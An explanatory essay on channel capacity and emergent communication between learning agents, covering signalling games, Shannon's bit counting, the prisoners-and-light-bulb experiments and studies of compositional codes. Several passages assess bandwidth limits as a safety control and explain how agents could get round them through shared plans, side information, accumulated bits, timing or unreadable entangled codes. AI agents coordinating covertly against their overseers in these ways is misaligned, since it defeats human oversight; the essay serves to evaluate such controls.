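# How channel capacity shapes the coordination of learning agents

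## What channel capacity is and how agents learn to signal

Channel capacity is the most information, in bits, that a communication channel can reliably carry per use. Engineers developed the idea for telegraphs and telephones, but it also applies to computer programs that learn to work together. If a designer gives two such programs a shared goal and a channel but no language, the programs often develop their own signals. Researchers call this emergent communication, and have studied it in small neural networks, teams of agents in simulated worlds, and, more recently, language models.

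The designer sets the channel's capacity by deciding how many symbols there are, how long a message can be, and how often an agent can send one. Any such restriction is a bandwidth limit. Bandwidth limits are easy to impose and check, so they appeal to people who worry about what artificial agents might arrange among themselves. It is much less clear that they hold the agents back, because the agents might pack more information into each symbol, rely on knowledge they already share, or pass information by a route that nobody thought of as a channel.

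### The signalling game

Most of the experiments derive from a game in the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). W. V. Quine had argued that language could not have begun with agreed conventions, because people would have needed language to make the first agreement. Lewis replied that a convention needs no agreement. It is a regularity in how people act in a recurring situation, which each person expects the others to follow and prefers to follow as long as they do. American drivers keep to the right because they expect other drivers to do so, and would keep to the left if everyone else did.

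In a signalling game, a sender learns something about the world but cannot act on it, and a receiver can act but knows only which signal the sender chose. Both get a payoff that depends on whether the act suits the world. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020) discuss Lewis's own example, from the American Revolution, in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*. The sexton of a Boston church hangs one lantern if the British army is coming by land and two if it is coming by sea, and Paul Revere sees the lanterns and prepares the matching defence. The sexton's rule maps situations to signals, and Revere's maps signals to acts. Neither can do better by changing only his own rule. The opposite code, two lanterns for land and one for sea, would work equally well. When agents learn such a mapping from situations to messages, it is called an emergent code.

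*Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) presents the game in its usual form, with equal numbers of states, signals and acts. Exactly one act is right for each state, and both players score 1 if the receiver picks it and 0 otherwise. With three states there are six perfect codes, one for each way of assigning the three signals to the states. Other, less successful arrangements are also stable. The sender may send the same signal in every state while the receiver ignores it. Or the sender may use one signal for two states and leave another unused, with no reason to start using it because the receiver's response to it does not help.

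Skyrms reports that in the simplest game, with two equally likely states, almost every starting point leads an evolving population to a perfect code. The equations for this evolution also describe a limiting case of trial-and-error learning. With three states, or with two states, one much more common than the other, a non-negligible share of starting points leads to a code that never distinguishes some of the states. Agents can therefore leave capacity unused because they got stuck with such a code, so a failure to coordinate over a narrow channel is weak evidence that the channel was too narrow.

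In the modern version, both players are neural networks. The sender takes in an object and produces a sequence of symbols, and the receiver takes in the symbols and makes a choice. As Rita, Michel and colleagues (2024) explain in *Language Evolution with Deep Learning*, the experimenter has to choose a vocabulary and a maximum length before the game starts, so these experiments have a bandwidth limit even when no one is studying it. Denamganaï and Walker (2020), in *ReferentialGym*, sort the many variants by what each player sees and does. The receiver may have to reconstruct the object or pick it out of a set that includes distractors. The sender may see the whole set or only the target, which changes the number of bits the players need.

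### Counting bits

The way to count comes from Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Shannon set meaning aside. What matters to the engineer is that a message is "one selected from a set of possible messages", and the size of that set fixes how much a choice from it can convey. A teletype with 32 symbols carries 5 bits per symbol, because 2^5 = 32. A vocabulary of V symbols and a fixed length L give a message space of V^L messages, and without noise the capacity of such a channel is

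L × log2(V) bits per message.

Shannon's general definition covers noise as well. Let X be what goes into the channel and Y what comes out. The entropy H(X) = −Σ p log2(p), summed over the possible inputs and their probabilities p, measures how uncertain the receiver is before anything arrives. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) measures how uncertain the receiver remains afterwards, on average. The difference between them is the mutual information of input and output, and capacity is the largest value it can take:

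C = max [H(X) − H(X|Y)],

where the maximum runs over all the frequencies with which the sender might use the various inputs. Without noise the receiver has no uncertainty left, so H(X|Y) is zero. H(X) is then largest when the sender uses every message equally often, which gives back L × log2(V). Noise makes the capacity smaller.

*From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on eight objects, each red or blue, a circle or a square, and small or large. If all eight are equally likely, naming one takes log2(8) = 3 bits. Two symbols from a vocabulary of two give only four messages, or 2 bits. The receiver can make only one guess per message, so when choosing among all eight objects it can be right at most half the time. Two symbols from a vocabulary of three give nine messages, or about 3.17 bits, so the agents can name every object with one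 message left over as spare capacity.

In published experiments, channels often have far more capacity than the task requires. *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2022) tabulates the channels that researchers have used. In one case, two networks had to communicate about 1,000 inputs, which takes at most 10 bits. Their messages could contain up to 30 symbols from an alphabet of 40, enough to carry about 160 bits.

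### What both sides already know

A sender needs three bits to tell a receiver which of eight objects it means if the receiver knows nothing about which it is. If the receiver already knows something, the sender needs fewer. For example, Shannon mentions that telegraph companies sent standard anniversary greetings as short strings of numbers. In a more extreme case, the digits of pi don't need to be sent at all, because a machine at the receiving end can compute them.

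Side information is whatever the sender and receiver both already know. If X is now the thing to be named and Y is the side information, the sender must still supply an average of H(X|Y) bits, rather than H(X). Shannon proved a closely related theorem about repairing garbled messages. A helper who can see both the original message X and the garbled copy Y needs a correction channel with a capacity of at least H(X|Y).

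The example with eight objects shows how large the effect can be. In each round, Talebirad and colleagues showed both agents the same four of the eight objects, one of which was the target. Suppose such agents have only the 2-bit channel, which is too small to give each of the eight objects its own message.

- If the receiver must choose among all eight objects, the agents succeed at most half the time.
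- If the receiver sees the four candidates but the sender sees only the target, their best code lets pairs of objects share a message. The receiver is in doubt only when both members of a pair turn up together, and the success rate rises to 11 in 14, or 79 percent.
- If both see the candidates and have settled on a fixed order for the eight objects, the sender can signal whether the target comes first, second, third or fourth among those present. They never fail.

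An overseer who set the limit by counting objects would have judged 2 bits too few for the task.

The same arithmetic applies to plans. Suppose the agents share a list of 2^k joint plans before they start. Each plan may specify what every agent does at every step and in every contingency, and may take millions of bits to write out. The sender needs only k bits to indicate a plan's place on the list. The number of bits depends on how many plans the list contains, not on how complex they are. Ten bits pick one plan out of 1,024. The sexton's lanterns carried one bit and set off preparations that would have taken pages to describe. Bits can also accumulate over time, so one bit per step for 20 steps can distinguish slightly more than a million plans.

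A team can coordinate even with zero bits (k = 0), when its list contains a single plan. Lewis imagines four campers who agree that each will look for firewood in a different direction. Years later they have forgotten the agreement, and a newcomer who never heard of it has replaced one of them, yet each still goes in the right direction without discussion.

The argument holds only if the list exists beforehand. Shannon's theory limits how much new information the agents can share, which helps an overseer. If the channel is the only link between the agents, a k-bit message can make the receiver's behaviour reflect at most k bits of what the sender alone has found out. Two agents can use one bit to carry out an elaborate scheme they already share, but a sender who discovers a random 20-digit password needs about 66 bits to pass it on, however good the code.

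### Caps, costs and noise

A hard cap fixes the set of messages agents can send. Learning cannot make up for a set that is too small for the task. Once the set is large enough, the cap gives the agents no incentive to use less of it.

A penalty on length leaves the message space unchanged but subtracts from the reward for every symbol, which favours short messages for common situations and longer ones for rare situations. Shannon's example is a source that produces four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A fixed-length code uses two binary digits per letter. The code 0, 10, 110, 111 uses 1.75 on average, which equals the entropy of the source, so no code can have a lower average.

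Communication can also stop altogether if signalling reduces the sender's payoff too much. Skyrms considers two equally likely states and two signals, one of which reduces the sender's payoff while the other does not, perhaps because it consists of keeping quiet. A receiver without useful information still guesses right half the time, so a working code adds half a point per round on average. The sender uses the payoff-reducing signal in half the rounds, so if it loses more than one point each time, signalling is never worthwhile, even though the channel could carry a full bit. If the loss is smaller, sending that signal in one state and staying silent in the other makes a complete code, in which silence is as informative as the signal.

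Noise corrupts some symbols on the way, so agents have to spend part of their message space on guarding against errors.

### How agents arrive at a code

Networks usually start with random codes and improve them in one of two ways. The first is trial and error with a shared reward. The sender tries a message, the receiver acts on it, and if the outcome is good, training makes those choices slightly more likely in the same circumstances. Rita and colleagues consider this the more realistic method because the agents stay separate, but the feedback is erratic and training is hard to get right.

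The other method passes gradients through the channel. A gradient measures how a small change in each of a network's internal numbers would alter its error. Discrete symbols normally block gradients, because a symbol cannot change by a small amount. Foerster and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by connecting the sender's output directly to the receiver's input during training. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the message in training is a real number, to which the system adds noise before squeezing it into the range from 0 to 1. The receiver's error then flows back to correct the sender. In use, the system reduces the number to a single bit, which is 1 if the number is positive and 0 if not. A related technique, the Gumbel-Softmax, passes approximate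 gradients through a channel of discrete symbols. *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025) instead keeps the channel discrete in both training and use, and passes no gradients through it, to stay closer to human language.

Rita and colleagues remark that gradient training treats the two agents "as if they were mentally connected". A bandwidth limit caps the messages, but much richer corrections pass between the agents during training, which is when they can acquire a shared list of plans. Language-model agents can learn to signal without further training. In Talebirad and colleagues' experiment, the models never changed, and the agents worked out a code from a record of earlier rounds.

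### Compositional and entangled codes

Capacity settles how many things a code can tell apart. It leaves open which code the agents adopt, and some codes are much easier for an outsider to read. Here are two codes for four objects, both using two symbols from a vocabulary of two:

| Object | Compositional code | Entangled code |
|---|---|---|
| red circle | aa | aa |
| red square | ab | ab |
| blue circle | ba | bb |
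| blue square | bb | ba |

In the compositional code, the first symbol stands for the colour and the second for the shape, so anyone who has learned three of the messages can work out the fourth. In the entangled code, the first symbol still stands for the colour, but a "b" in second place means a square if the first symbol is "a" and a circle if it is "b", so nobody can read the second symbol on its own. Both codes use the full 2 bits and communicate without error. Planer and Godfrey-Smith make the same point with binary numerals, in which each digit has a fixed value for its place. If we shuffled which numeral goes with which number, each numeral would still identify a number, but we could no longer work out that number from the place values of the digits.

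Researchers commonly measure the difference by topographic similarity. For every pair of objects, they count the features in which the objects differ and the positions in which their messages differ, then correlate the two counts. In the compositional code, the counts are equal for all six pairs of the four objects, so the correlation is 1. In the entangled code, the red circle and the blue square differ in both features, but their messages, aa and ba, differ in only one position. The red circle and the blue circle differ in one feature, but their messages, aa and bb, differ in both positions. Over all six pairs, the correlation is −0.5.

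Compositional codes are rare among codes that work. There are 24 ways to assign the four messages to the four objects, and 8 of them are compositional. For the eight objects and messages of three symbols from a vocabulary of two, 48 of the 40,320 assignments are compositional, or one in 840. Agents that need only distinct messages have no particular reason to arrive at one of the 48. More capacity does not necessarily help. The nine-message channel has slightly more capacity than this eight-message one but allows no compositional code for the eight objects. Three features would have to share two positions, and a position carrying two features would need four symbols, but the vocabulary has only three.

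Even so, Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026), in *CtD*, say the field's key assumption is that a discrete channel with restricted capacity encourages compositional codes, because agents with little room will have to reuse parts. But the entangled code in the table above reuses "a" and "b" just as often, so reusing parts does not make a code compositional. Carmeli and colleagues also stress that making the channel discrete is not sufficient. Galke and colleagues add that neural networks usually have enough memory to store a separate message for every meaning, and that in experiments they have coped well with new objects without a compositional code. Agents with a tight channel may therefore still be able to coordinate, but in a code that their overseers cannot easily read.

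### What a lasting limit would have to do

Some safety proposals would restrict the bandwidth between artificial agents so that they cannot coordinate against the people in charge of them. To last, such a limit would have to stay below the amount of information the unwanted coordination requires. A higher limit might work while agents use their channel inefficiently, but it would stop working once they learned to use it well. The required amount is a conditional entropy, the information agents still need to exchange given what they already share through common training, common instructions or earlier conversations. It falls as the agents come to share more, and an overseer will seldom know what it is.

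The limit would also have to cover every route by which information can travel, including timing, silence and visible actions. Lewis describes rival firms that are afraid to discuss prices because that would be an illegal conspiracy. Instead, they follow the prices of whichever firm moves first, so those prices serve as a message. But the limit must leave enough bits for the agents' legitimate work, or nobody will keep it in place.

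A limit of k bits per step slows unwanted coordination when the agents must pass on new details that only one of them knows, and no code can remove that delay. But one bit is enough if they only need to start a plan they already share at the same moment.

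## One bit at a time: the prisoners and the light bulb

In 2016, researchers mostly at the University of Oxford trained neural networks to communicate through a light bulb. Foerster, Assael and colleagues introduced the task in *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* and returned to it later that year with a better training method in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. As far as they knew, nobody had previously got deep networks to develop a code through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward.

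The task comes from a riddle. A warden puts 100 prisoners in separate cells. Each day he picks one at random, possibly the same one as the day before, and takes him to a room that contains only a light bulb and its switch. The prisoner sees whether the light is on and may flip the switch. He may also announce that all 100 prisoners have visited the room. If he is right, everyone goes free; otherwise, the warden executes them all. The prisoners can agree on a plan beforehand, but after that the bulb is their only means of communication. It holds one bit, which each visitor can overwrite.

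In the usual solution, the prisoners appoint one prisoner as the counter. The light starts off. Each of the others turns it on the first time he finds it off, and otherwise leaves it alone. Only the counter turns it off, and when he has found it on 99 times he makes the announcement. The bulb holds only one bit at a time, so the counter keeps the running total in his head.

This takes a long time, because once the light is on, nothing more can happen until the counter's next visit, which is 100 days away on average. Majerech (2022), in *100 prisoners and a lightbulb*, gives the expected number of visits for n prisoners as

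n(n − 1) + n(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1)),

which is about 10,418 for 100 prisoners. At one visit a day, that is 28.5 years. According to van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and Wu, in *One Hundred Prisoners and a Lightbulb*, the prisoners can get this down to about 10 years if they all know that there is exactly one visit a day. They then always know the date, so they can agree that the light means different things at different times. In some periods it might stand for one prisoner counted, and in others for ten. Majerech's best strategy takes fewer than 3,390 visits. The bulb's capacity is the same in all these solutions, and the prisoners save nearly 20 years by using side information.

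### Two ways to learn

The networks played a smaller version with three or four prisoners. The deadline for n prisoners was 4n − 6 days, or 6 days for three and 10 for four. The team earned 1 point for a correct announcement, lost 1 for a false one, and scored 0 if time ran out. The agents could not confer beforehand, so they had to learn a plan during training.

The group compared two methods. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), each network estimates how much reward will follow from each action and each message it could choose. The agent usually picks the action and message with the highest estimates and occasionally picks at random. It learns whether a message was good only from the team's reward. Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) is the gradient method described earlier, in which the receiver's error corrects the sender directly during training.

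The group ran each method with and without parameter sharing. With sharing, all the agents run copies of one network, and each copy receives its agent's number so that the agents can take on different roles. In use, the copies act separately and can communicate only through the bulb. But because the same network has learned both to set the light and to read it, all the agents share a code from the start.

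### Three prisoners, then four

With three prisoners, both methods found an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes, with or without sharing. DIAL with sharing was the fastest. The group extracted the strategy it had learned:

- On day 1, the visitor turns the light on.
- On day 2, the visitor turns it off if he was also there on day 1. If he is new, he leaves it on.
- From day 3, a returning visitor does nothing. A new visitor who finds the light off turns it on, and a new visitor who finds it on makes the announcement.

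From the end of day 2, "off" means that one prisoner has visited and "on" means that two have. Each visitor knows the date and remembers whether he has been there before, so he needs only one bit from the bulb. The third prisoner to arrive makes the announcement on his first visit, so the code needs no signal for three, and even a team that could read the warden's records would be no faster. Without a deadline, this strategy would take 5.5 days on average, compared with 10.5 for the counter's method.

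With four prisoners, DIAL with sharing again did best. DIAL without sharing did about as well as RIAL with sharing, and RIAL without sharing did no better than a team with no messages at all. A silent team can still earn about 0.56 points on average by having whoever is in the room on day 10 make the announcement, because all four prisoners have visited by then in 78 percent of games. A team that always knew who had visited would earn 0.78 on average.

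An anonymous reviewer of *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* objected that even the best method missed the optimum with four prisoners, despite about ten times as much training, and took this as a sign that it would not scale. But the paper measures its agents against a team that knows who has visited, and no one-bit strategy can match that team when there are four prisoners. The light would have to distinguish one, two and three earlier visitors, which takes log2(3), or about 1.58 bits. If one setting means "three", so that the fourth prisoner can make the announcement at once, the other has to cover both "one" and "two". A first-time visitor who finds the light in that second setting on day 4 cannot tell which number it means, so he must leave the same signal in either case. The next first-time visitor then cannot know whether he is the third or the fourth.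 The one-bit limit therefore accounts for some of the shortfall, but it is hard to say how much because the paper does not report the best score that one bit allows.

Learning was also an obstacle. The group counted 4^1,092 possible strategies for each agent in the three-prisoner game and 4^88,572 in the four-prisoner game. These counts are too high because they include choices an agent cannot make from its cell.

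Another riddle, from the earlier of the two papers, needs the same number of bits however large the group is. Prisoners stand in a line, each wearing a red or blue hat. Each sees only the hats in front of him, hears the answers given behind him, and must name the colour of his own hat. The prisoner at the back speaks first, and says "blue" if he sees an even number of blue hats and "red" if not. Everyone else can then work out his own colour from that one bit, the later answers he hears and the hats he sees. Foerster and colleagues found that their networks' answers matched this code every time for lines of three and five prisoners, 79.6 percent of the time for eight, and 52.6 percent for twelve, which is close to chance. The channel still had enough capacity for twelve prisoners, but the networks did not learn the code.

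### The digit games

The group also tested both methods on two games with pictures of handwritten digits. In the first, two agents each see a digit in red or green. Each agent sends one bit to the other and then chooses between two actions. An agent wins or loses 2 points depending on its action, its own colour and whether the other agent's digit is odd or even. It also wins or loses 1 point depending on that action, whether its own digit is odd or even, and the other agent's colour.

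One bit can report either whether a digit is odd or even or what colour it is. An agent that knows whether the other agent's digit is odd or even can always win the 2 points, while the 1-point part averages out to zero. If the agents send colours instead, each can secure only the 1 point. If they send odd or even, a second bit would not raise their reward, because when the two parts of the reward call for different actions, an agent should follow the larger one. DIAL with parameter sharing reached the best score, while RIAL fluctuated among worse codes.

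An appendix to the paper uses a simpler game to explain why RIAL got stuck. The sender and receiver each see a different random bit, and both bits determine whether the receiver's action wins or loses a point. Until the receiver has learned to use the message, it wins half the time whatever it does. Every message earns the sender zero on average, so trial and error gives it no reason to prefer one. Skyrms's unused signal stayed unused for much the same reason. Under DIAL, the sender also learns how the receiver's estimate would have changed if the message had been slightly different. That correction depends on what the receiver saw and did, so the corrections do not cancel out.

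In the second game, the digits have no colour and the agents have five steps. At each step, each agent sends the other one bit. At the end, each guesses the other's digit, and every correct guess earns half a point. The fifth bit arrives too late to use, which leaves four. Identifying one of ten equally likely digits takes log2(10), or about 3.32 bits, so four bits are enough, since they allow 16 messages. DIAL learned a binary code for the ten digits and reached optimal performance, while RIAL failed to learn.

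The cap was one bit per step throughout, but the amount the agents could tell each other depended on how long the game lasted:

| Steps in the game | Useful bits | Possible messages | Most digits the receiver can get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 40% |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 80% |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 100% |

Limiting the bits sent per step therefore doesn't limit the total, because the receiver's network can accumulate them in an internal state that it keeps from one step to the next, just as the counter kept a tally in his head. To limit the total, a designer would also have to limit the number of steps or how much the receiver can store between them.

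### Why training needed noise

Because DIAL's messages are real numbers during training, a single message can carry much more than one bit. A sender could learn to send 0.1 for the digit 1, 0.2 for the digit 2 and so on, and the receiver could learn to read these values perfectly. In use, however, the system converts every message to 0 or 1, so most of the digits become indistinguishable. The group calls this over-encoding.

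Adding noise during training blurs messages that are close together. The function that squeezes each message into the range from 0 to 1 flattens out at both ends, so only inputs within a span of about 10 produce noticeably different outputs. Suppose signals must be six standard deviations apart for the receiver to distinguish them reliably. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, about four signals fit into the span, which gives 2 bits. At a standard deviation of 2, there is barely room for two signals. Noise also does the least damage at the flat ends, so training pushes the messages there. In the switch riddle, messages bunched around the middle without noise but split into two groups with it.

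How much noise the agents needed depended on how much reward they could have gained by sending more information. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tested agents on the second digit game, with two to five steps and five levels of noise, and compared their scores in use with their scores in training. At a noise level of 0.5, agents with four useful bits did slightly better in use than in training, because the noise was gone. Four bits were enough to name every digit, so these agents had nothing to gain from sending more. Agents with only one useful bit kept about 70 percent of their training score. Extra information would have raised their reward, so they learned a richer code, which stopped working once the system cut their messages to bits. With enough noise, the messages always settled into clean bits, even where a richer code would have scored better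 in training, but without noise they never did.

The weak limit held when the agents had enough bits and failed when they had too few. An overseer who limits bandwidth to prevent coordination will want the agents to have too few bits, and so has to expect the same pressure on the limit. In this experiment, over-encoding hurt the agents because the channel had a hard limit during use. If the channel had leaked then in the same way, they would have kept the benefit of over-encoding.

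### Later work with discrete messages

The switch riddle has since become a routine exercise. *JaxMARL* (2023), a software library for training teams of agents, includes it as a debugging tool.

Much of the later work concerns the gap between the real-valued messages agents send in training and the bits they send in use. *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation* (Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues, 2023) compared DIAL's method with several others. One of these, the straight-through estimator, sends actual bits during training but computes the gradients as if the messages had not been converted to bits. In one game, five agents each received a number from 0 to 255, broadcast eight bits, and had to say whether all the numbers were the same. The straight-through estimator came close to a perfect score after about 5,000 rounds of training.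 The methods that add noise to messages only started to improve after 15,000, because their messages first had to grow strong enough to stand out from the noise.

The agents need eight bits to be certain. If the game draws the numbers independently whenever they differ, agents that reported only "odd" or "even" would still be right in about 97 percent of rounds.

In another test, the channel sometimes flipped a bit. The methods that add noise in training found codes that mostly survived these errors, while the straight-through estimator ended up sending the same message for both possible inputs. Vanneste and colleagues suggest that noise makes agents try out more codes. Their own method, which adds noise but still sends actual bits in training, was the only one that did not fail on any task.

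Another approach uses shared randomness. The sender adds a random amount to its message before rounding it, and the receiver subtracts the same amount afterwards. The agents exchange actual bits even in training, but the channel behaves mathematically like a noisy analogue one, so gradients can pass through it. A project described in Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Multi-Agent Planning* used this method to match the performance of agents that exchange 32-bit numbers, while sending up to 34 times fewer bits.

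In *Learning what to say and how precisely*, Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues (2025) extended the method and penalized agents for longer messages, so that the agents learned how many bits to send. In a small test, a speaker had to tell a listener which square of an 8×8 grid was the goal. The speaker learned to send 0.25 bits on average for the most common goal and about 16 for the rarest. Only six squares were ever the goal, so a fixed code would have needed just 3 bits, fewer than the learned code's average of 4.75. Kapoor and colleagues instead compare the learned code with a fixed code of 6 bits, enough for all 64 squares.

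Agents can also learn a numbered list of possible messages and send only the number of the entry nearest to their original, real-valued message. According to *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026), this keeps most of the information in the original. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) trained simulated drones that chose each message from a list of 128, which takes 7 bits. They then approximated each drone's network with a decision tree, a series of simple tests that ends in an action. Using software, they calculated that drones following the trees would collide 0.3 percent of the time, below their limit of 1 percent. The trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9 percent of the time. Agreement was 12 to 14 percentage points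 lower for drones that sent real-valued messages.

In this case, limiting the drones to discrete messages made their coordination easier to check without preventing it. The calculation covers the trees, not the networks, but simulations of the networks gave results within 0.6 percentage points of it. The trees are also hard to read because each drone's tree has about 1,800 branching points, whereas the three-prisoner strategy fits into a few lines.

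## How close to the minimum a learned code can get

In the digit game, 16 messages were enough for the agents to communicate ten digits. Two experiments published in 2020 used larger tasks and reduced the number of available messages towards the minimum, to find out how much spare capacity networks need to learn a code. An overseer can calculate the minimum from the number of things the agents have to tell apart. If trained agents always needed far more capacity than this minimum, an overseer could set a bandwidth limit above it and still prevent them from learning a code.

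### Between 20 and 24 bits

Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, used objects with six features, which the paper calls concepts. Each feature has ten possible values, so there are one million different objects. The sender sees an object and sends a string of bits, and the receiver has to name all six values. Resnick and colleagues varied the string's length from 19 to 25 bits and the two networks' combined number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) from about 72,000 to 1.5 million. They trained each combination ten times from different random starting points.

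Each object can be written as a six-digit number, and there are two obvious ways to put that number in binary. Converting the whole number takes 20 bits, which is the minimum because log2(1,000,000) is 19.93. This code uses 95 percent of the 1,048,576 available messages. Converting each digit separately takes 4 bits per digit, as in the digit game, or 24 bits in all. This second code is compositional, since each feature has its own bits, but it uses only 10 of the 16 patterns in each group of four bits, and so only 6 percent of its 16.8 million messages.

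Between these two points, a code can keep some features separate and merge others. Two features together have 100 combinations, which fit into 7 bits instead of the 8 they need when encoded separately. Three have 1,000, which fit into 10 bits instead of 12. For each length, the table gives the code with the fewest entries to look up.

| Bits | Messages per object | Tidiest code | Entries in its codebook |
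|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.05 | two groups of three features | 2,000 |
| 21 | 2.1 | three pairs | 300 |
| 22 | 4.2 | two pairs and two single features | 220 |
| 23 | 8.4 | one pair and four single features | 140 |
| 24 | 16.8 | six single features | 60 |

A denser code needs a larger codebook, and so more memory. The group therefore expected that networks that were too small would learn nothing, while those that were too large would memorise a message for every training object and then fail on new ones. Only networks of intermediate size would find a compositional code that also worked for new objects. To test this, the group held back from training every object that combined two particular values.

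No network learned the task with 20 bits or fewer. Failure was inevitable at 19 bits, which allow only 524,288 messages, too few for a perfect code. A perfect code exists at 20 bits, and the paper attributes the failure there to the difficulty of training. The first of two network designs began to succeed at 22 bits. The second, similar in size but with smaller input tables and larger memories, did not succeed at 22. The threshold therefore depends on how the parameters are distributed within the network as well as on how many there are.

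In the first design, parameters and bits were partly interchangeable. The smallest networks succeeded only when the channel had room for the compositional code, while larger ones succeeded with fewer bits. A code for a million objects needs at least 24 bits to give each feature its own bits, so the larger networks that used fewer must have used entangled codes. With 22 bits or more, networks above about 366,000 parameters almost always handled combinations held back from training, so they had not just memorised a list.

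The group found no sign of the expected upper limit on network size, either with up to 1.5 million parameters or in a version with four features, where the minimum is 14 bits. One run, with 971,400 parameters and 24 bits, did behave as predicted. It scored 100 percent on the training objects and zero on a set of new combinations, and its code was entangled even though the channel had room for a compositional one.

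The networks may have been too small to show the effect. By the paper's rough estimate, memorising a message for every object takes parameters in proportion to the number of objects times the number of bits. Here that product is at least 20 million, more than ten times the number of parameters in the largest networks. The paper also suggests that this type of network tends towards compositional codes anyway.

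### Two or three spare bits

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, approached the minimum with a similar game and many more channels. Their objects had two to four features with 4 to 100 values each. The sender described an object in a message of fixed length, and the receiver had to name the value of every feature. Both were recurrent networks, which process a message one symbol at a time while updating an internal memory. They trained the agents on 90 percent of the objects and tested them on the rest. A run counted as successful if the agents got more than 99.9 percent of the training objects right.

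In games with at least 625 objects, the smallest message space that worked averaged 5.9 messages per object, or about 2.6 spare bits (log2(5.9)). Resnick and colleagues' networks had 4.2 messages per object at 22 bits, or about 2.1 spare bits. It is encouraging that the results are so close, because the two experiments used different networks and training methods.

The average of 5.9 is imprecise, however, because the standard deviation was 4.4 and the group tried only a handful of channel sizes for each game. With 10,000 objects, the smallest message space that worked had 125,000 messages, and the next smaller one tried had 15,625. The threshold for those games could therefore lie between 0.6 and 3.6 spare bits.

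The full list of settings, in an appendix, also shows that success depended on more than capacity. In one game, the objects had two features with 50 values each. The agents succeeded with two symbols from a vocabulary of 100 but failed with four symbols from a vocabulary of ten, although both channels allow 10,000 messages. In another game, four symbols from a vocabulary of five gave exactly as many messages as there were objects, 625. The agents succeeded when the objects had four features with five values each, but failed when they had two features with 25 values each. It seems to help if the channel has one position for each feature and one symbol for each value. But that was not enough in larger games, where every attempt at the exact minimum failed.

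Capacity well above the threshold did no harm. Chaabouni and colleagues found that agents with far more messages than objects handled new objects just as well. Talebirad and colleagues report that surplus capacity generally helped their language-model agents, and that having exactly eight messages for eight objects was fragile.

### Finding a code and using it

A trained sender always chooses the same message for the same object, so the spare bits carry nothing extra. A code for 10,000 objects uses at most 10,000 messages, however many the channel allows. In principle, a sender could still pass on details that the receiver doesn't need. Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*. The sender saw an 8-bit number and could send one of 1,024 symbols, enough for 10 bits. The receiver already knew some of the eight bits and had to work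 out the whole number.

In successful runs, the messages carried close to the number of bits the receiver lacked, even though nobody had rewarded the agents for being brief. When the receiver knew five of the eight bits, the sender sent only slightly more than three. The exception was when the receiver knew all eight bits. The sender's messages still varied with the number, but the receiver ignored them.

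An overseer who measured the traffic would thus find agents using close to the minimum, even over a channel that allowed much more. So the agents need the spare capacity to find a code, but not once they have one. If a sender has learned a 24-bit code for the million objects, someone could number the messages it uses and transmit the numbers instead, which would take 20 bits and lose no information. In this game, a program that can do arithmetic doesn't even need to search for a code. It can read the six values as a decimal number, convert it to binary and immediately use about 95 percent of the possible 20-bit messages.

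The failures at 20 bits therefore result from training these networks by gradual correction over the channel they will later use. A limit that relied on these failures would stop working if the agents got their code another way, such as from a designer, a program, or earlier practice over a wider channel. A limit of 19 bits would still work in all these cases, as long as every object is equally likely and the receiver has no side information.

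### Entangled codes and new objects

Agents may not need a compositional code to talk about new objects, so a useful code may still be hard to read. Chaabouni and colleagues compared accuracy on new objects with three measures of compositionality. The first was topographic similarity. The second, positional disentanglement, is high if each position in the message is informative about only one feature. The third is high if each symbol is informative about only one feature, regardless of its position. Only 4 of 141 settings showed a significant correlation between accuracy and any of these measures.

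With three measures and a significance threshold of 1 in 100, chance could produce about four such settings. But most settings had at most ten runs, so a correlation had to reach roughly 0.8 to be significant, and the tests would have missed a moderate link. The group's closer look at one setting is better evidence. In that setting, the objects had two features with 100 values each, and the messages had three symbols from a vocabulary of 100. Among codes that were more than 98 percent accurate on new objects, topographic similarity ranged from 0.11 to 0.64.

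Of the codes that scored above 0.5 on positional disentanglement, 90 percent were more than 80 percent accurate on new objects. Many codes with lower scores also worked for new objects.

The number of objects did predict success. Agents that trained on a game with 100 objects got none of the new ones right, while those with 10,000 got nearly all of them right. Variety also mattered. When the group kept the number of training objects fixed but drew them from larger and larger sets, each value appeared alongside a smaller share of the others, and accuracy on new objects fell from 93 percent to 67 and then to 23.

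Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, objected that the test was too easy, because the agents had seen every value many times. They repeated the game with one value that appeared in only three training objects, and tested the agents on all the other objects that contained it. The original networks got almost none of them right. A design with an attention mechanism, which lets a network focus on particular parts of its input, averaged 42 percent. Only pairs of agents whose codes had high positional disentanglement or topographic similarity did well. Some pairs with fairly compositional codes still failed, so Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary but not sufficient.

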